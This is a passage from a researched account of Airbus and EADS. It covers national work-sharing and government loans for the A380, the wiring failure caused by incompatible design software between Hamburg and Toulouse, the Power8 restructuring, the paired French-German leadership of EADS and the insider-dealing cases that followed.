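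| Country | Loan for the A380 | Part of all A380 loans | Share of the consortium | Main work on Airbus airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €1.21 billion | 37% | 37.9% | Cockpit, parts of the fuselage, most final assembly |
| Germany | €942 million | 29% | 37.9% | Much of the fuselage, vertical tail, some final assembly |
| Britain | £530 million | 23% | 20% | Wings |
| Spain | €376 million | 11% | 4.2% | Horizontal tailplane |

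The loan amounts come from Bloomberg, and the percentages assume that the British loan was the remainder of the €3.3 billion total. The countries' shares of the loans only loosely match their ownership shares. Spain provided 11 percent of the loans but held 4.2 percent of the consortium, which suggests that a small owner could pay for a larger part in a single aircraft. Germany's share of the loans was noticeably smaller than its ownership share.

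Britain makes the wings at Broughton in Wales. Germany's fuselage work is centred on Hamburg, and Spain builds tailplanes near Madrid and Cádiz. Each site finishes its section as far as it can and sends it to the final assembly line, where workers join the sections into an aircraft. Airbus carries most sections in specially built cargo planes. The largest parts of the A380 did not fit, so they travelled to Toulouse by ship, river barge and night-time road convoy. Around 2006 Airbus had about forty sites in Europe, according to Behrens and Clouet.

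### How Toulouse and Hamburg divided the A380

Final assembly is a small part of the work of building an airliner, but governments competed hardest for it. Seabright observed that politicians favour projects that offer many photo opportunities. An assembly line, where finished aircraft roll out and customers collect them, offers more of these than a factory that makes tailplanes.

Airbus assembled all its aircraft in Toulouse until the early 1990s, when Hamburg won assembly of the A321, a longer version of the A320. Hamburg later got the shorter A319 as well. By the end of the decade both cities wanted to assemble the A380, and public authorities in both prepared land for it. Hamburg filled in part of the Mühlenberger Loch, a shallow bay of the Elbe next to the factory, despite objections from conservationists. The authorities around Toulouse laid out a new industrial zone beside the airport.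 American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* reports that the WTO later found Airbus had received over €1 billion in infrastructure support between 1989 and 2001, including land, industrial buildings and runway extensions.

The partners divided work on the A380 between Toulouse and Hamburg. Toulouse won the final assembly line. Hamburg won the work on large fuselage sections, painting and cabin fitting, along with the right to deliver aircraft to customers in Europe and the Middle East. Fuselage sections therefore went from Hamburg to Toulouse for assembly, and the assembled aircraft flew to Hamburg to have its cabin fitted. Aircraft for Asian airlines then returned to Toulouse for delivery.

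Both cities could claim a victory, but the company had to duplicate work as a result. Behrens and Clouet report that Toulouse assembled the A380 to French standards while the sites that finished it worked to German ones, and that each country kept its own test facilities and procedures. Such differences contributed to the A380's production failure in 2006.

Hamburg was also supposed to become the main assembly site for the A320 family and its eventual successor. The A320 was the best-selling Airbus, but the wide-body aircraft assembled in Toulouse earned higher margins, so it is hard to say which city benefited more. The division was never completed. Airbus postponed the investment needed for a successor to the A320, and Toulouse kept its A320 line. After the last A380 left Toulouse, Airbus set up assembly of the A321, which had also been meant for Hamburg, in the empty hall.

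### Did fixed specialisation help or harm Airbus?

Behrens and Clouet think that the network of specialised sites was the main reason for Airbus's success. Each site did what it already knew how to do, close to its suppliers and to university researchers in the same field. They add that Boeing's production was just as complex and spread over even greater distances, so dispersion alone can't have been a severe disadvantage.

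A secure share of the work also made it reasonable to invest for decades. Hawker Siddeley's expensive machine tools would have been a poor purchase if the firm had expected to compete for the wings of every new model. The political effect was probably as important. Ministers in four countries had factories to defend whenever an aircraft lost money, which helps explain why the loans continued through many years without profit.

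Yet the same security protected sites whether or not they performed well. A firm certain of its share of the work has less reason to cut its prices, and a government that has lent money for a plant will resist closing it. When managers tried to sell several French and German plants after 2007, the German side rejected an American bidder, Spirit AeroSystems, because it feared losing expertise. The main European bidders were too weak financially, and most of the planned sales failed.

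Boeing had been freer than Airbus to sell its plants. In 2005 it sold the factory in Wichita, Kansas, that became Spirit, without needing a foreign government's consent. But Boeing bought Spirit back in 2025 after years of quality problems, so that freedom was less valuable than it had seemed, and Airbus may have lost little by keeping its plants.

No one can reliably estimate what the fixed division cost, because for thirty years the members hid their production costs even from one another. The division suited the early aircraft better than the later ones. On the first Airbus models, a site could build its section largely on its own and send it to Toulouse. By the time of the A380, the sections were so complex and interdependent that engineers in different countries had to design them together. Behrens and Clouet think dividing work by national shares reached its limit at this point.

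## The A380 wiring failure and the plant cuts that followed

An airliner's wiring runs through every section of the fuselage, so the sites that build the sections have to agree on where each cable goes. On the A380, the Hamburg and Toulouse sites worked from designs that did not match. When workers tried to connect the sections, some of the cables were too short, and fixing the problem delayed the aircraft by about two years.

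### Why the cables did not fit

Each A380 contains 530 kilometres of cable, 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. Christian Streiff, then head of Airbus, gave these figures to employees in an October 2006 speech that FlightGlobal published. He called the wiring twice as complex as that of the A340-600, the next largest Airbus. Assembly workers install the wires in *harnesses*, which are bundles that specialists have already cut to length and fitted with connectors. They fasten each harness along a planned route. If engineers change the route after the specialists have made the harness, the harness may be too short.

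To plan the routes, engineers draw each part in computer-aided design software. They then combine the drawings in a *digital mock-up*, a three-dimensional model of the whole aircraft, and look for places where a cable would run into a wall or bend too sharply. Dolezal (2008), who worked in the Airbus mock-up team in Bremen, writes in *Success Factors for Digital Mock-ups (DMU) in complex Aerospace Product Development* that manufacturers could use such models to cut back drastically on checks with expensive hardware. But with fewer physical checks, an error in the model may go unnoticed until workers try to fit the cables into the fuselage.

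CATIA is a design program made by the French firm Dassault Systèmes. Airbus's German and Spanish offices used version 4 and its French and British offices used version 5, according to Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*. Version 5 was a complete rewrite. Calleam's *Airbus*, a case note on the project, cites reports that the two versions differed in how they calculated the tightest bend a wire could take.

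This mattered because the design kept changing. Airlines wanted different cabins, and flight tests showed that some equipment had to move. Each time, engineers in Hamburg had to reroute cables, but they could not add their changes to the common mock-up in France. Tom Williams, head of Airbus programmes, said in The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) that the German engineers had entered their work in ways that distorted the results. Airbus therefore made wiring harnesses that did not match the aircraft it was building.

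Fuselage sections reached the final assembly line with incomplete wiring. Some wires were too short to connect the main fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to make the bends in the design. In AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006), Williams described brackets that did not fit where the engineers had expected and walls that workers found where the drawings showed open space. Many of the wires were aluminium, which loses more length in a bend than copper does, and the models had not allowed for this. A cable laid from front to back could end half a metre short.

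The sources disagree about what was wrong with the software. The Seattle Times describes CATIA version 4 as limited to two dimensions, while Behrens and Clouet quote a claim that the German side had always resisted CATIA altogether. Yet Streiff listed version 4 among the proven tools he was having installed at all the A380 sites, which would have made little sense if version 4 had been at fault. In its announcement, reported in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), Airbus blamed the late introduction of the three-dimensional mock-up and its users' inexperience. CNNMoney similarly reported that Hamburg had initially drawn in two dimensions while Toulouse worked in three. The safest conclusion is that the sites' tools were incompatible and that Hamburg started routing cables in three dimensions too late.

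Incompatible software also caused the failure only where engineers had to fit a lot of wiring and keep revising it. If Shelley is right, Spain used the same version as Germany, but Streiff traced the production problem to the harnesses in the forward and rear fuselage, not to the Spanish tailplane.

### Rewiring by hand and the collapse of the schedule

Airbus sent people from Hamburg to Toulouse to finish the wiring by hand. Behrens and Clouet report that only they could do it, because the assembly instructions existed only in German. About 2,000 German technicians worked beside 900 French ones from 2006 to 2008, although Airbus had intended the arrangement to be temporary. The Germans earned much more, and their French colleagues blamed them for the problem. Louis Gallois, who replaced Streiff after a few months, had to step in several times to calm people down.

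Replacing the cables was slow because many of them ran behind air-conditioning ducts, and the engineers had to enter every change in both the aircraft's production records and the design model. Meanwhile, a production hall in Hamburg that should have held nearly 600 workers had only a few dozen. Airbus cut the A380 workers there to 28 hours a week on full pay and still sent dozens of them each day to mop floors that were already clean.

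Streiff considered closing the line until engineers had corrected the design. John Leahy, the head of sales, argued that restarting it might take two years and that many of the 166 firm orders would be gone by then. Airbus kept the line open and accepted the cost. The French Assemblée nationale heard that the company could use an industrial process to wire aircraft only from the twenty-sixth onwards, and that the first 25 would be very expensive to build.

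Airbus announced the first delay, of two to six months, in June 2005, DW reported. On 13 June 2006 it cut its delivery plan for the following years, and its parent company, EADS, forecast in *Revised Airbus A380 delivery schedule* (2006) that profit from the A380 would be about €500 million a year lower than planned from 2007 to 2010. On 3 October Streiff announced a further delay, averaging more than a year. The table combines his figures with the earlier plans, which FlightGlobal compared in June.

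| Year | Deliveries planned before June 2006 | Plan of June 2006 | Plan of October 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007 | 20–25 | 9 | 1 |
| 2008 | 35 | 26–30 | 13 |
| Total by end of 2008 | 57–62 | 36–40 | 14 |

In four months Airbus had cut about three-quarters of the A380 deliveries it had planned to make by the end of 2008. It now expected to deliver 25 aircraft in 2009 and to reach full production in 2010, with 45 deliveries.

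The October announcement added €2.8 billion to the €2 billion of lost profit that EADS had forecast in June, according to Harrison (2006), in *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs*. The total of €4.8 billion covered the years to 2010 and included compensation to airlines. The Assemblée nationale heard that the company would also be short of €6.3 billion in cash and would recover only some of the lost profit after 2010. Airbus (2007) reported that EADS's operating profit fell from €2.9 billion in 2005 to €399 million in 2006, partly because of two other aircraft, the A350 and the military A400M.

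Airbus scheduled the first A380 delivery, to Singapore Airlines, for 15 October 2007, according to AviationPros' *Will Airbus Recover?*, and the airline began carrying passengers on 25 October. The rest of the business had kept running well. In 2006 Airbus expected to deliver a record 430 or so aircraft and had orders for another 2,100.

### Did national politics cause the failure?

The economist Xavier Vives, writing for the Spanish business school IESE (2011), counts Airbus's troubles among the damage done by economic nationalism. This could mean that governments interfered in the design, or that dividing the company along national lines left it unable to coordinate its engineers. There is no sign that ministers chose the engineers' software, and the case for the second explanation is much stronger.

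Behrens and Clouet argue that Airbus had never really integrated its design and computing departments. Noël Forgeard, who ran Airbus until 2005, had asked engineers in every country to use one design system, but those in Germany kept their own. Airbus had legally been a single company since 2001, so in principle he could have insisted, but Streiff told employees that "shadow hierarchies" remained from an unfinished integration. FlightGlobal wrote in 2010 that country managers had enlisted politicians from their own countries in internal fights over work and resources. A dispute about software could therefore become a dispute about Hamburg's future, which gave managers a reason to put it off.

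Politics also influenced where the wiring was done. Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* traces Hamburg's fuselage work on the A380 to the division of work that Airbus needed to win government loans. Hamburg was new to complex wide-body assembly and had to start with an aircraft whose wiring was notoriously difficult. If Airbus had been free to choose, it might have given the job to a more experienced site or let Hamburg learn on something simpler.

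In *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms*, Seabright (2011) discusses in general terms what political sponsorship costs the firms themselves. The chapter appears in *Industrial Policy for National Champions* (Falck, Gollier and Woessmann), a volume of economists' arguments for and against state support. Seabright had earlier judged that Europe would probably earn a good return on its public investment in Airbus. The idea of a hidden cost is useful for understanding the A380 because the loan contracts put no price on it. The German government could count the jobs in Hamburg that came with its loan, but nobody counted what it would cost if managers in Toulouse could not make Hamburg change its methods. The concept does not prove that sponsorship caused this failure, since private companies also have departments that refuse to change.

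Much of what went wrong could have happened in a company from a single country. Williams said the bottlenecks first appeared in spring 2005, because designers had underestimated how much airlines' requirements would vary and change. Andreas Fehring, a quality expert at Airbus, told Kingsley-Jones that engineers could not verify some aspects of the cable routes until the aircraft flew. Tom Enders, who took over Airbus in 2007, told FlightGlobal, "We underestimated the complexity of the aircraft and had to adapt."

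Managers also made the delay worse. FlightGlobal pointed out in June 2006 that Airbus had built full-size test rigs for the aircraft's systems and cabin but had apparently overlooked the production process. Streiff described a culture in which "truth was not brought to light" and held managers "with several passports" responsible. Jean-François Knepper, a French union leader, claimed that the Germans had hidden the problem to save German jobs. He was arguing at the time that Germany should bear most of the cuts, so his claim is weak evidence. Still, poor management and national rivalry can overlap, since managers who fear losing work to another country have an extra reason to hide bad news.

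An earlier Airbus delay supports the view that ordinary error caused the A380 wiring failure. Moxon reported that the first deliveries of the A340-600 slipped by three months in 2000 after a mix-up over design standards at the British wing plant in Broughton. The plant's suppliers had been struggling since Airbus introduced a new three-dimensional design system. France and Germany were not competing over those wings, so a change of design software could evidently disrupt production without any rivalry between them. The delay was also a warning to Airbus, on a much smaller scale, of what could happen on the A380.

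### What Boeing's 787 can and cannot establish

Boeing, which had no rival governments among its shareholders, had promised the first 787, a long-distance airliner made largely of carbon fibre, for May 2008. It delivered the aircraft in September 2011, a delay of more than three years, which was longer than the A380's.

Boeing had asked its suppliers to pay for much of the 787's development and to share the risk. *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development* (2016) argues that Boeing and its suppliers shared the wrong risk and so ended up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Here each firm was better off being late, and the paper suggests that most of the delay may have been deliberate. McMillan (2024) puts more blame on Boeing itself, listing poor governance and badly designed executive incentives alongside the company's product delays.

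The comparison with the 787 shows that a manufacturer without political divisions can be that late too, so the length of the A380's delay is not evidence of political interference. Politics may still have done harm at Airbus, because two projects can be late for different reasons, and the 787 was a different kind of aircraft, with different materials and contracts. With only one delayed aircraft from each manufacturer to compare, nobody can work out how many months of the A380's delay came from the national division.

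Both companies spread the design among organisations with their own interests, and neither kept enough control over how the pieces fitted together. At Airbus these organisations were national, and governments were ready to defend them. That probably explains why the mismatch between Hamburg and Toulouse lasted so long after managers had recognised the need for a single system. It does not explain why the wiring was so hard to design or why the warnings took so long to reach top management.

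### Power8 and the argument over equal sacrifice

On the day he announced the third delay, Streiff also launched a restructuring programme, Power8. Airbus published the details on 28 February 2007 (Airbus 2007). The company wanted to raise its yearly operating profit by €2.1 billion from 2010 and to generate €5 billion in additional cash by the same year. It was responding to the weak dollar as well as the A380 delays. Airbus paid most of its costs in euros but sold its aircraft in dollars, and it calculated that the weak dollar had made it 20 percent less competitive in six years. Airbus would probably have cut some costs even without the wiring failure.

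Airbus planned to cut 10,000 overhead posts over four years. Half were held by its own employees and half by temporary staff or subcontractors working on its sites. Airbus had 57,000 employees and 30,000 subcontractors, so the plan covered about one post in nine. It proposed no forced redundancies at first, but said it would consider other measures if too few people left voluntarily within 12 to 18 months.

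| Part of Airbus | Posts to be cut | Share of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,700 | 37% |
| France | 3,200 | 32% |
| Britain | 1,600 | 16% |
| Central organisation, based in Toulouse | 1,100 | 11% |
| Spain | 400 | 4% |

Each side could use these figures to claim it was giving up more. Germany lost more posts than the French subsidiary, but the French total rises to 4,300 if the central organisation is included. Germany's 37 percent share of the cuts was close to its 37.9 percent stake in the old consortium.

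The governments had started arguing about fairness before Airbus published a plan. In October 2006 the German economics minister, Michael Glos, demanded that the two countries share job cuts and closures equally and fairly, according to a trade report reposted on NYCAviation. Airbus announced its plan during the French presidential campaign, and Behrens and Clouet write that every candidate defended the French jobs. Gallois promised to spread the burden in a "fair and equitable manner" and to preserve the balance among the founding nations.

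This promise limited what he could change. Airbus officials admitted to The Seattle Times that moving each A380 back and forth between the two cities was hard to justify on industrial grounds. Tim Clark, president of Emirates, the A380's largest customer, thought Airbus could build aircraft 20 to 30 percent more cheaply if it reorganised. However, when Horst Niehus, head of the German works council, asked about Hamburg's A380 work, Gallois replied that everything was open to discussion, but that he knew what it would mean to move something from Hamburg to Toulouse. Niehus took this as a promise that the work would stay.

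In the end, Airbus gave work to both cities. Toulouse got assembly of the A350 and took over from Hamburg some early work on the A320 and A380 cabins. Hamburg kept the main cabin installation and got another A320 assembly line. Airbus expected the assembly line changes to provide only 3 percent of the savings and changes to the plants another 12 percent, together about €315 million a year. Almost two-thirds of the total was to come from lower overheads and cheaper purchasing.

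Airbus looked for partners or buyers for six plants. It considered partnerships at Filton in Britain, Méaulte in France and Nordenham in Germany, and options including sale for Laupheim and Varel in Germany and Saint-Nazaire-Ville in France. AIN (2007) reported that workers at three German sites went on strike in June 2007. The following year Airbus sold Laupheim to the German firm Diehl and the French firm Thales for an estimated €200 million. It also sold part of Filton to GKN, a British manufacturer that promised to keep production there.

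The other sales failed, partly because of the banking crisis, and EADS put the remaining plants into two subsidiaries. Premium Aerotec took Nordenham, Varel and an EADS plant in Augsburg, while Aerolia took the two French sites and a new plant in Tunisia. EADS guaranteed jobs at Premium Aerotec until 2013. In return, the workforce had to become more productive and save €22.5 million a year.

Even identical treatment would have affected the two countries differently, because German labour law gives employees a say in company decisions. This slowed the job cuts in Germany, while the French sites began cutting quickly, and French workers feared that they would bear the whole burden. In November 2008 German unions went on strike and won concessions that management had refused to the French unions, which complained of double standards. Management had to guarantee both sides equal treatment. According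 to Behrens and Clouet, each side complained that the company had no common approach, but neither helped to reach a European compromise.

In September 2008 Airbus announced a further €650 million of savings by 2012, of which €300 million would come from moving engineering and manufacturing work abroad, according to AIN's *Airbus Unveils Power8 Plus* (2008). Behrens and Clouet report that unions objected to Airbus becoming a company that kept only design and final assembly in Europe.

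### Which functions Airbus integrated

The reorganisation changed who gave the orders more than it changed where people worked. Airbus had eight "centres of excellence", groups of plants specialising in particular parts of the aircraft, and had organised them by country. It replaced them with four that crossed borders:

- fuselage and cabin
- wings and pylons, the structures that hold the engines
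- the rear fuselage and tail
- aerostructures, which covered smaller fuselage assemblies and interior furnishing

All four reported to one head of operations. Airbus also set up transnational organisations for aircraft programmes and purchasing, and finished merging support functions such as finance and personnel. The heads of the national companies still dealt with national laws and represented Airbus in their countries, but they lost authority over operations. The new structure took effect on 1 October 2007, according to Airbus' *Key Power8 milestone achieved* (2007).

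The main change in how Airbus designed aircraft came with the A350. An Airbus manager told Dassault Systèmes that on earlier programmes each site had kept its own digital mock-up. On the A350, everyone worked on one shared platform. Up to 4,000 people connected to it each day, 85 percent of them from suppliers. Dassault Systèmes sold Airbus the software and had an interest in praising the result, but the change did remove the separate models that had allowed the A380's designs to diverge.

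Airbus still kept national shares in the A350. It assigned about 35 percent of the responsibility for developing the aircraft to Germany, 35 percent to France, 20 percent to Britain and 10 percent to Spain. It also planned to give half of the structural work to suppliers who would share the risk, about twice the proportion on earlier aircraft. Boeing had organised the 787 in a similar way, and the 787's long delays were not yet public when Airbus made this choice in February 2007.

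## Paired French and German leadership, from 2000 to its end in 2007

While Airbus teams in Hamburg and Toulouse were working from different designs for the A380, Airbus's parent company, EADS, had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair. The founders of EADS had agreed on this *paired leadership* because neither side would accept the other as the senior partner.

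### A merger of equals between unequal firms

Three groups of owners created EADS in July 2000. DaimlerChrysler, the German-American carmaker, contributed its aerospace subsidiary Dasa, which included the German part of Airbus. The French state and Lagardère, a private media and defence group, contributed Aerospatiale Matra, which they had formed in 1999 from state-owned Aérospatiale and Lagardère's defence firm, Matra. SEPI, a Spanish state holding company, contributed CASA. In their October 1999 merger agreement, DaimlerChrysler Aerospace and Lagardère listed among their aims "quick progress towards the creation of an integrated Airbus company".

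The French firm, Aerospatiale Matra, was the largest of the three, with 1999 sales of €12.3 billion, compared with €9.2 billion for Dasa and €1.2 billion for CASA (Le Grand and Ries, 2007, *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution*, a report for the French Senate). Stakes in proportion to size would have made France the senior partner, so the founders separated economic interests from voting rights.

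According to EADS's share offering document, *144,807,407 Ordinary Shares* (2000), the main French shareholders came out of the merger with 45.6 percent of EADS and DaimlerChrysler with 37.3 percent. The French then sold most of their surplus on the stock market, and each side kept 30 percent under a joint pact. The French owners therefore received more money for their larger business, but no more votes than the German side. Behrens and Clouet write that Aérospatiale's employees long accused the state and Lagardère of selling off their company to achieve this parity.

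| Shareholder | Stake after the share offering | Covered by the pact's joint vote |
|---|---|---|
| SOGEADE (French state 15%, Lagardère 11.1%, BNP Paribas and AXA 3.9%) | 30.00% | Yes |
| DaimlerChrysler | 30.00% | Yes |
| SEPI (Spanish state) | 5.48% | Yes |
| DaimlerChrysler, additional shares | 2.73% | No, but it had to vote the same way |
| French state, additional shares | 1.14% | No, but it had to vote the same way |
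| Other investors and employees | 30.65% | No |

SOGEADE was a holding company that existed only to own the French stake. The French state owned half of it, and Lagardère and two financial firms, BNP Paribas and AXA, owned the other half.

### Why the German side resisted a French state shareholder

DaimlerChrysler strongly opposed letting the French state own part of EADS. Behrens and Clouet explain that in West German business culture the state was not supposed to interfere in managing a private, for-profit company. French officials could not imagine leaving such a strategic company to private investors, since the state had built up the French aircraft industry after the Second World War. Lagardère, a private company, made a compromise possible because it could represent the French side and mediate between the French government and DaimlerChrysler.

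The French government accepted several limits. It promised to hold no more than 15 percent of EADS and did not sign the main shareholder contract. The Assemblée nationale later heard that the pact also barred the government from having representatives on the EADS board.

The French state kept a veto through SOGEADE. Lagardère and the state each appointed four of SOGEADE's eight directors, and six had to approve any strategic alliance, purchase or sale worth more than €500 million, or large issue of new shares. If the state's directors blocked such a proposal, SOGEADE's representatives had to vote against it in the pact's decision-making body. A similar rule protected France's ballistic missile business.

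If the state used this veto on anything except missiles and caused a deadlock, DaimlerChrysler could make SOGEADE buy its entire stake at the market price. That 30 percent stake was worth about €4.6 billion at the offer price of €19 a share, so blocking one acquisition could have cost the French side far more than the acquisition itself. Le Grand and Ries complained that the pact gave the state no say over strategy. The complaint is partly fair, because the veto only allowed the state to block large deals.

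The German government was more involved in EADS than the country's business culture would suggest. It owned no shares in the company, but when DaimlerChrysler considered selling a 7.5 percent stake, a government spokesman said the shares "must remain in the German sphere" and insisted on preserving parity, according to IndustryWeek's *DaimlerChrysler Stake In EADS Must Remain German*.

### How the pact produced joint decisions

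The *shareholder pact* was the contract under which the main owners voted together and controlled appointments and share sales. SOGEADE, DaimlerChrysler and SEPI pledged their shares to a Dutch company, EADS Participations, which alone could vote them. The company cast almost two-thirds of all EADS votes as a block, enough to choose the whole board.

EADS Participations had nine directors: four French, four German and one Spanish. Most decisions needed six votes. With the Spanish director's support, the French or German directors still had only five, so neither group could pass these decisions without support from the other.

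The EADS board consisted of these nine directors and two independents, one chosen by each side, and decisions required seven of the eleven votes. Even with the support of its own independent and the Spanish director, each side had only six votes, so it still needed the vote of someone the other side had nominated. If one side had an empty seat, its remaining directors could cast as many votes as the other side's. For the first three years, the Spanish director also had a veto over matters concerning CASA.

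EADS had a procedure for deadlocks. If the two chief executives disagreed, they had to take the matter to the two chairmen. If the board could not decide, the question went to Jean-Luc Lagardère, who controlled the Lagardère group, and the head of DaimlerChrysler. If shareholders could vote on the matter, it then went to a general meeting at which the French, German and Spanish partners had no votes. Outside investors would have decided, which gave the partners a good reason to settle earlier.

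### Paired leadership in practice

Jean-Luc Lagardère and Manfred Bischoff, a DaimlerChrysler executive, were the first chairmen. The first chief executives were Philippe Camus, from the Lagardère group, and Rainer Hertrich, from Dasa. Unless the board acted, both chief executives had to agree before EADS could commit itself to anything.

The balance between French and Germans continued below them. The company's executive committee had eleven members, five from the French firms, five from Dasa and one from CASA. At Airbus, Noël Forgeard was chief executive and a German, Gustav Humbert, was his chief operating officer.

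According to Behrens and Clouet, when a German got a post, EADS had to create the same or a similar one for a French person. Every manager was also supposed to report to someone of the other nationality. Equal numbers at the top ensured neither country could commit the company alone. The reporting rule was probably meant to prevent a purely French or German chain of command from running part of the business without the other side's knowledge.

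EADS did not apply these rules everywhere. In 2000 it had one finance director and one head for each division, although Mediapart, a French news site, wrote that it had duplicated all its management posts. It kept parity by dividing these single posts between the French and the Germans. The reporting rule also had exceptions. In a list of responsibilities that Airbus (2006) published for EADS, two Germans and two Frenchmen reported to the French chief executive, and the heads of technology and personnel reported to both chief executives. FlightGlobal is therefore more accurate in writing that French managers "tended to" report to Germans and vice versa.

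Behrens and Clouet judge that the system quickly became unworkable. It duplicated work, made communication harder and added considerable costs, which they do not quantify. It also damaged trust, because every appointment raised the suspicion that nationality had counted for more than competence. A manager whom colleagues regard as a national representative has less authority over a plant in the other country, regardless of formal rank.

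Parity could also prevent EADS from growing. Forgeard wanted to combine the space businesses of EADS and Thales, a French defence electronics firm. The German partner rejected a takeover of Thales because it would have brought too much French influence into EADS. In April 2006 Thales instead agreed to take over the satellite business of Alcatel, another French company, and became EADS's main competitor in satellites. Any large purchase in France or Germany would have raised the same objection, even if it made commercial sense.

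DW's *EADS Streamlined* (2007) reported that many people blamed the two-headed structure for slow decisions. No one appears to have measured the delay, and Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries while the structure was in place. Louis Gallois, a later chief executive, told FlightGlobal that a strong dollar and Boeing's difficulties had hidden the company's internal problems in those years.

### The struggle over the succession

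According to FlightGlobal, the balance at the top worked reasonably well at first because the leaders got on. Its dependence on personal relationships made it fragile. When Jean-Luc Lagardère died in March 2003, EADS lost both its French chairman and the man the pact named to settle deadlocks for the French side. His son Arnaud succeeded him as chairman.

Behrens and Clouet describe what followed as trench warfare among the French. Managers from Matra, whom colleagues called the "Lagardère boys", had competed with managers from state-owned Aérospatiale since the merger, and now did so openly. The infighting reached the newspapers and the courts, most notoriously in the Clearstream affair, a scandal over forged lists of secret bank accounts that involved EADS managers and senior French politicians.

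The terms of Camus and Hertrich ended in 2005. Forgeard, who had run Airbus since 1998, became the French candidate to replace Camus. Camus and Forgeard had both made their careers in the Lagardère group, so their contest was not simply between the private and the state-owned firm. FlightGlobal reported that Forgeard also wanted to run all of EADS, which the German side could not accept without giving up parity.

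Forgeard was the French choice by late 2004, but EADS did not appoint him until June 2005, alongside Tom Enders, the German head of its defence business. The chairmen admitted to "intense discussions", Breaking Travel News reported. Humbert succeeded Forgeard at Airbus. The two countries might also have fought over a single chief executive's post, but paired leadership required them to agree on two appointments at once and then on who would supervise Airbus.

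### June 2006 and the resignations

On 13 June 2006 EADS announced the second A380 delay, caused by the wiring failure, and warned that profits would fall. The shares had closed that day at €25.42. The next morning they fell as low as €16.75, a drop of 34 percent, according to Mail & Guardian's *EADS stock price plunges on Airbus delays* (2006). They recovered to €18.73 by the close, down 26 percent, The Independent reported. The fall wiped out €5.5 billion of market value, according to The Star's *French court suspends Airbus insider trading trial* (2014). Behrens and Clouet give a fall of 36 percent, which is probably a mistake because it exceeds the drop at the morning's low.

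Arnaud Lagardère told Le Monde that EADS faced "a major crisis" and questioned how much Humbert had known, according to The Irish Times' *EADS faces 'major crisis' from Airbus delays*. He also planned to discuss Forgeard's position with Bischoff. On 2 July the board accepted Forgeard's and Humbert's resignations, so each country lost one senior manager.

Gallois, then head of the French railways and a former chief executive of Aérospatiale, replaced Forgeard, while Enders stayed. The French finance minister, Thierry Breton, had reportedly wanted to change the paired structure, but the industrial shareholders blocked him, according to International Business Times' *EADS Stocks Still Down After Airbus Shakeup*. In public, Breton said the system was working.

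Christian Streiff, a Frenchman who spoke German, came from the building materials company Saint-Gobain to run Airbus and reported to Enders. He left in October, after little more than three months. Gallois took over Airbus while remaining joint chief executive of EADS. If July's reporting lines had still applied, he would have reported to Enders as head of Airbus while being his equal at EADS.

### The insider-dealing cases

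The share-price fall drew attention to shares that managers and shareholders had sold earlier in the year. Behrens and Clouet date the managers' sales to the day before the announcement, but filings with the French market regulator, the AMF, put them in March. Forgeard had exercised options worth $3.1 million, and three of his children had each sold shares worth $1.75 million, according to AviationPros' *EADS to Launch Probe into A380 Delays amid Management Fractures*. An EADS representative said knowledge of the delays had not prompted Forgeard's sales. In April, DaimlerChrysler and Lagardère had each sold 7.5 percent of EADS.

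Small shareholders complained, and a criminal investigation began in November 2006. The AMF investigated separately. French deputies also wanted to know what the government had known, because the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, had bought some of Lagardère's shares before the price fell. Arnaud Lagardère told the Assemblée nationale that the state had known what he knew.

In November 2009 the AMF's sanctions committee cleared EADS and all the managers. De Vauplane, Daigre and colleagues (2010), in *Chronique droit financier et boursier*, explain its reasons. Under the law at the time, inside information had to be precise, and important enough that a reasonable investor might act on it. The investigators had relied on three things that managers had learned by the spring of 2006:

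- EADS's internal profit forecasts. The committee found those for later years too uncertain, and those for 2006 not clearly different from what analysts expected.
- A change to the A380 schedule. At that stage it affected one aircraft out of 27, and the committee considered such production problems normal.
- An increase in the A350's development cost from €4.35 billion to €5.6 billion. This depended on design changes that the board had not approved.

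The news that caused the June collapse came later and was much more serious. The committee therefore found that what the managers knew did not count as inside information, not that they had been unaware of any problems.

The regulator also cleared Lagardère and Daimler, DaimlerChrysler's successor, according to The National's *EADS cleared after inquiry*. The criminal case continued because the offence did not require the information to be important in this sense. In December 2013 a court ordered seven current or former managers and the two companies to stand trial, as JURIST's *France court orders trial in insider trading investigation* (2013) reported. The trial opened in October 2014, but the judges suspended it after a day of legal argument.

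In March 2015 France's Constitutional Council ruled that the state could not pursue insider dealing through both the regulator and the criminal courts. Two months later the Paris criminal court ended the case against all nine defendants, according to The Irish Times' *French court halts Airbus insider trading trial*. Neither the regulator nor the criminal court found anyone guilty, but the court never ruled on whether the sales had been legal.

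The investigations added to the mistrust between the two sides. The regulator investigated Enders, among others, and Behrens and Clouet report that some people in Germany saw the inquiries as a French attempt to weaken the German managers.

### The agreement of July 2007

Nicolas Sarkozy became French president in May 2007 and raised the structure of EADS on his first visit to Berlin. On 16 July he and Chancellor Angela Merkel presented a new structure in Toulouse. The terms appear in Lagardère's *EADS core shareholders decide on changes in management and leadership structure* (2007).

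| Post | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of EADS | Arnaud Lagardère (French) and Rüdiger Grube (German) | Rüdiger Grube |
| Chief executive of EADS | Louis Gallois (French) and Tom Enders (German) | Louis Gallois |
| Chief executive of Airbus | Louis Gallois | Tom Enders, reporting to Gallois |

Fabrice Brégier, a Frenchman, was to support Enders as chief operating officer of Airbus. DaimlerChrysler and SOGEADE each gave up two board seats. The new board had four independent directors, the chairman, the chief executive, two more representatives from each large partner, and one from SEPI.

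Gallois gained real authority. The board now decided most matters by simple majority. He could approve investments of up to €350 million himself, whereas the old board had to approve major projects above €200 million. He could also choose the managers of most subsidiaries.

French and German directors still both had to approve major strategic and investment decisions and the appointment of the chairman and of the chief executives of EADS and Airbus. The nationalities in the top posts were to alternate after five years, and Arnaud Lagardère was to succeed Grube. The shareholders promised to choose the "best man for the job" while preserving balance, but did not explain what they would do if choosing the best candidate would upset that balance.

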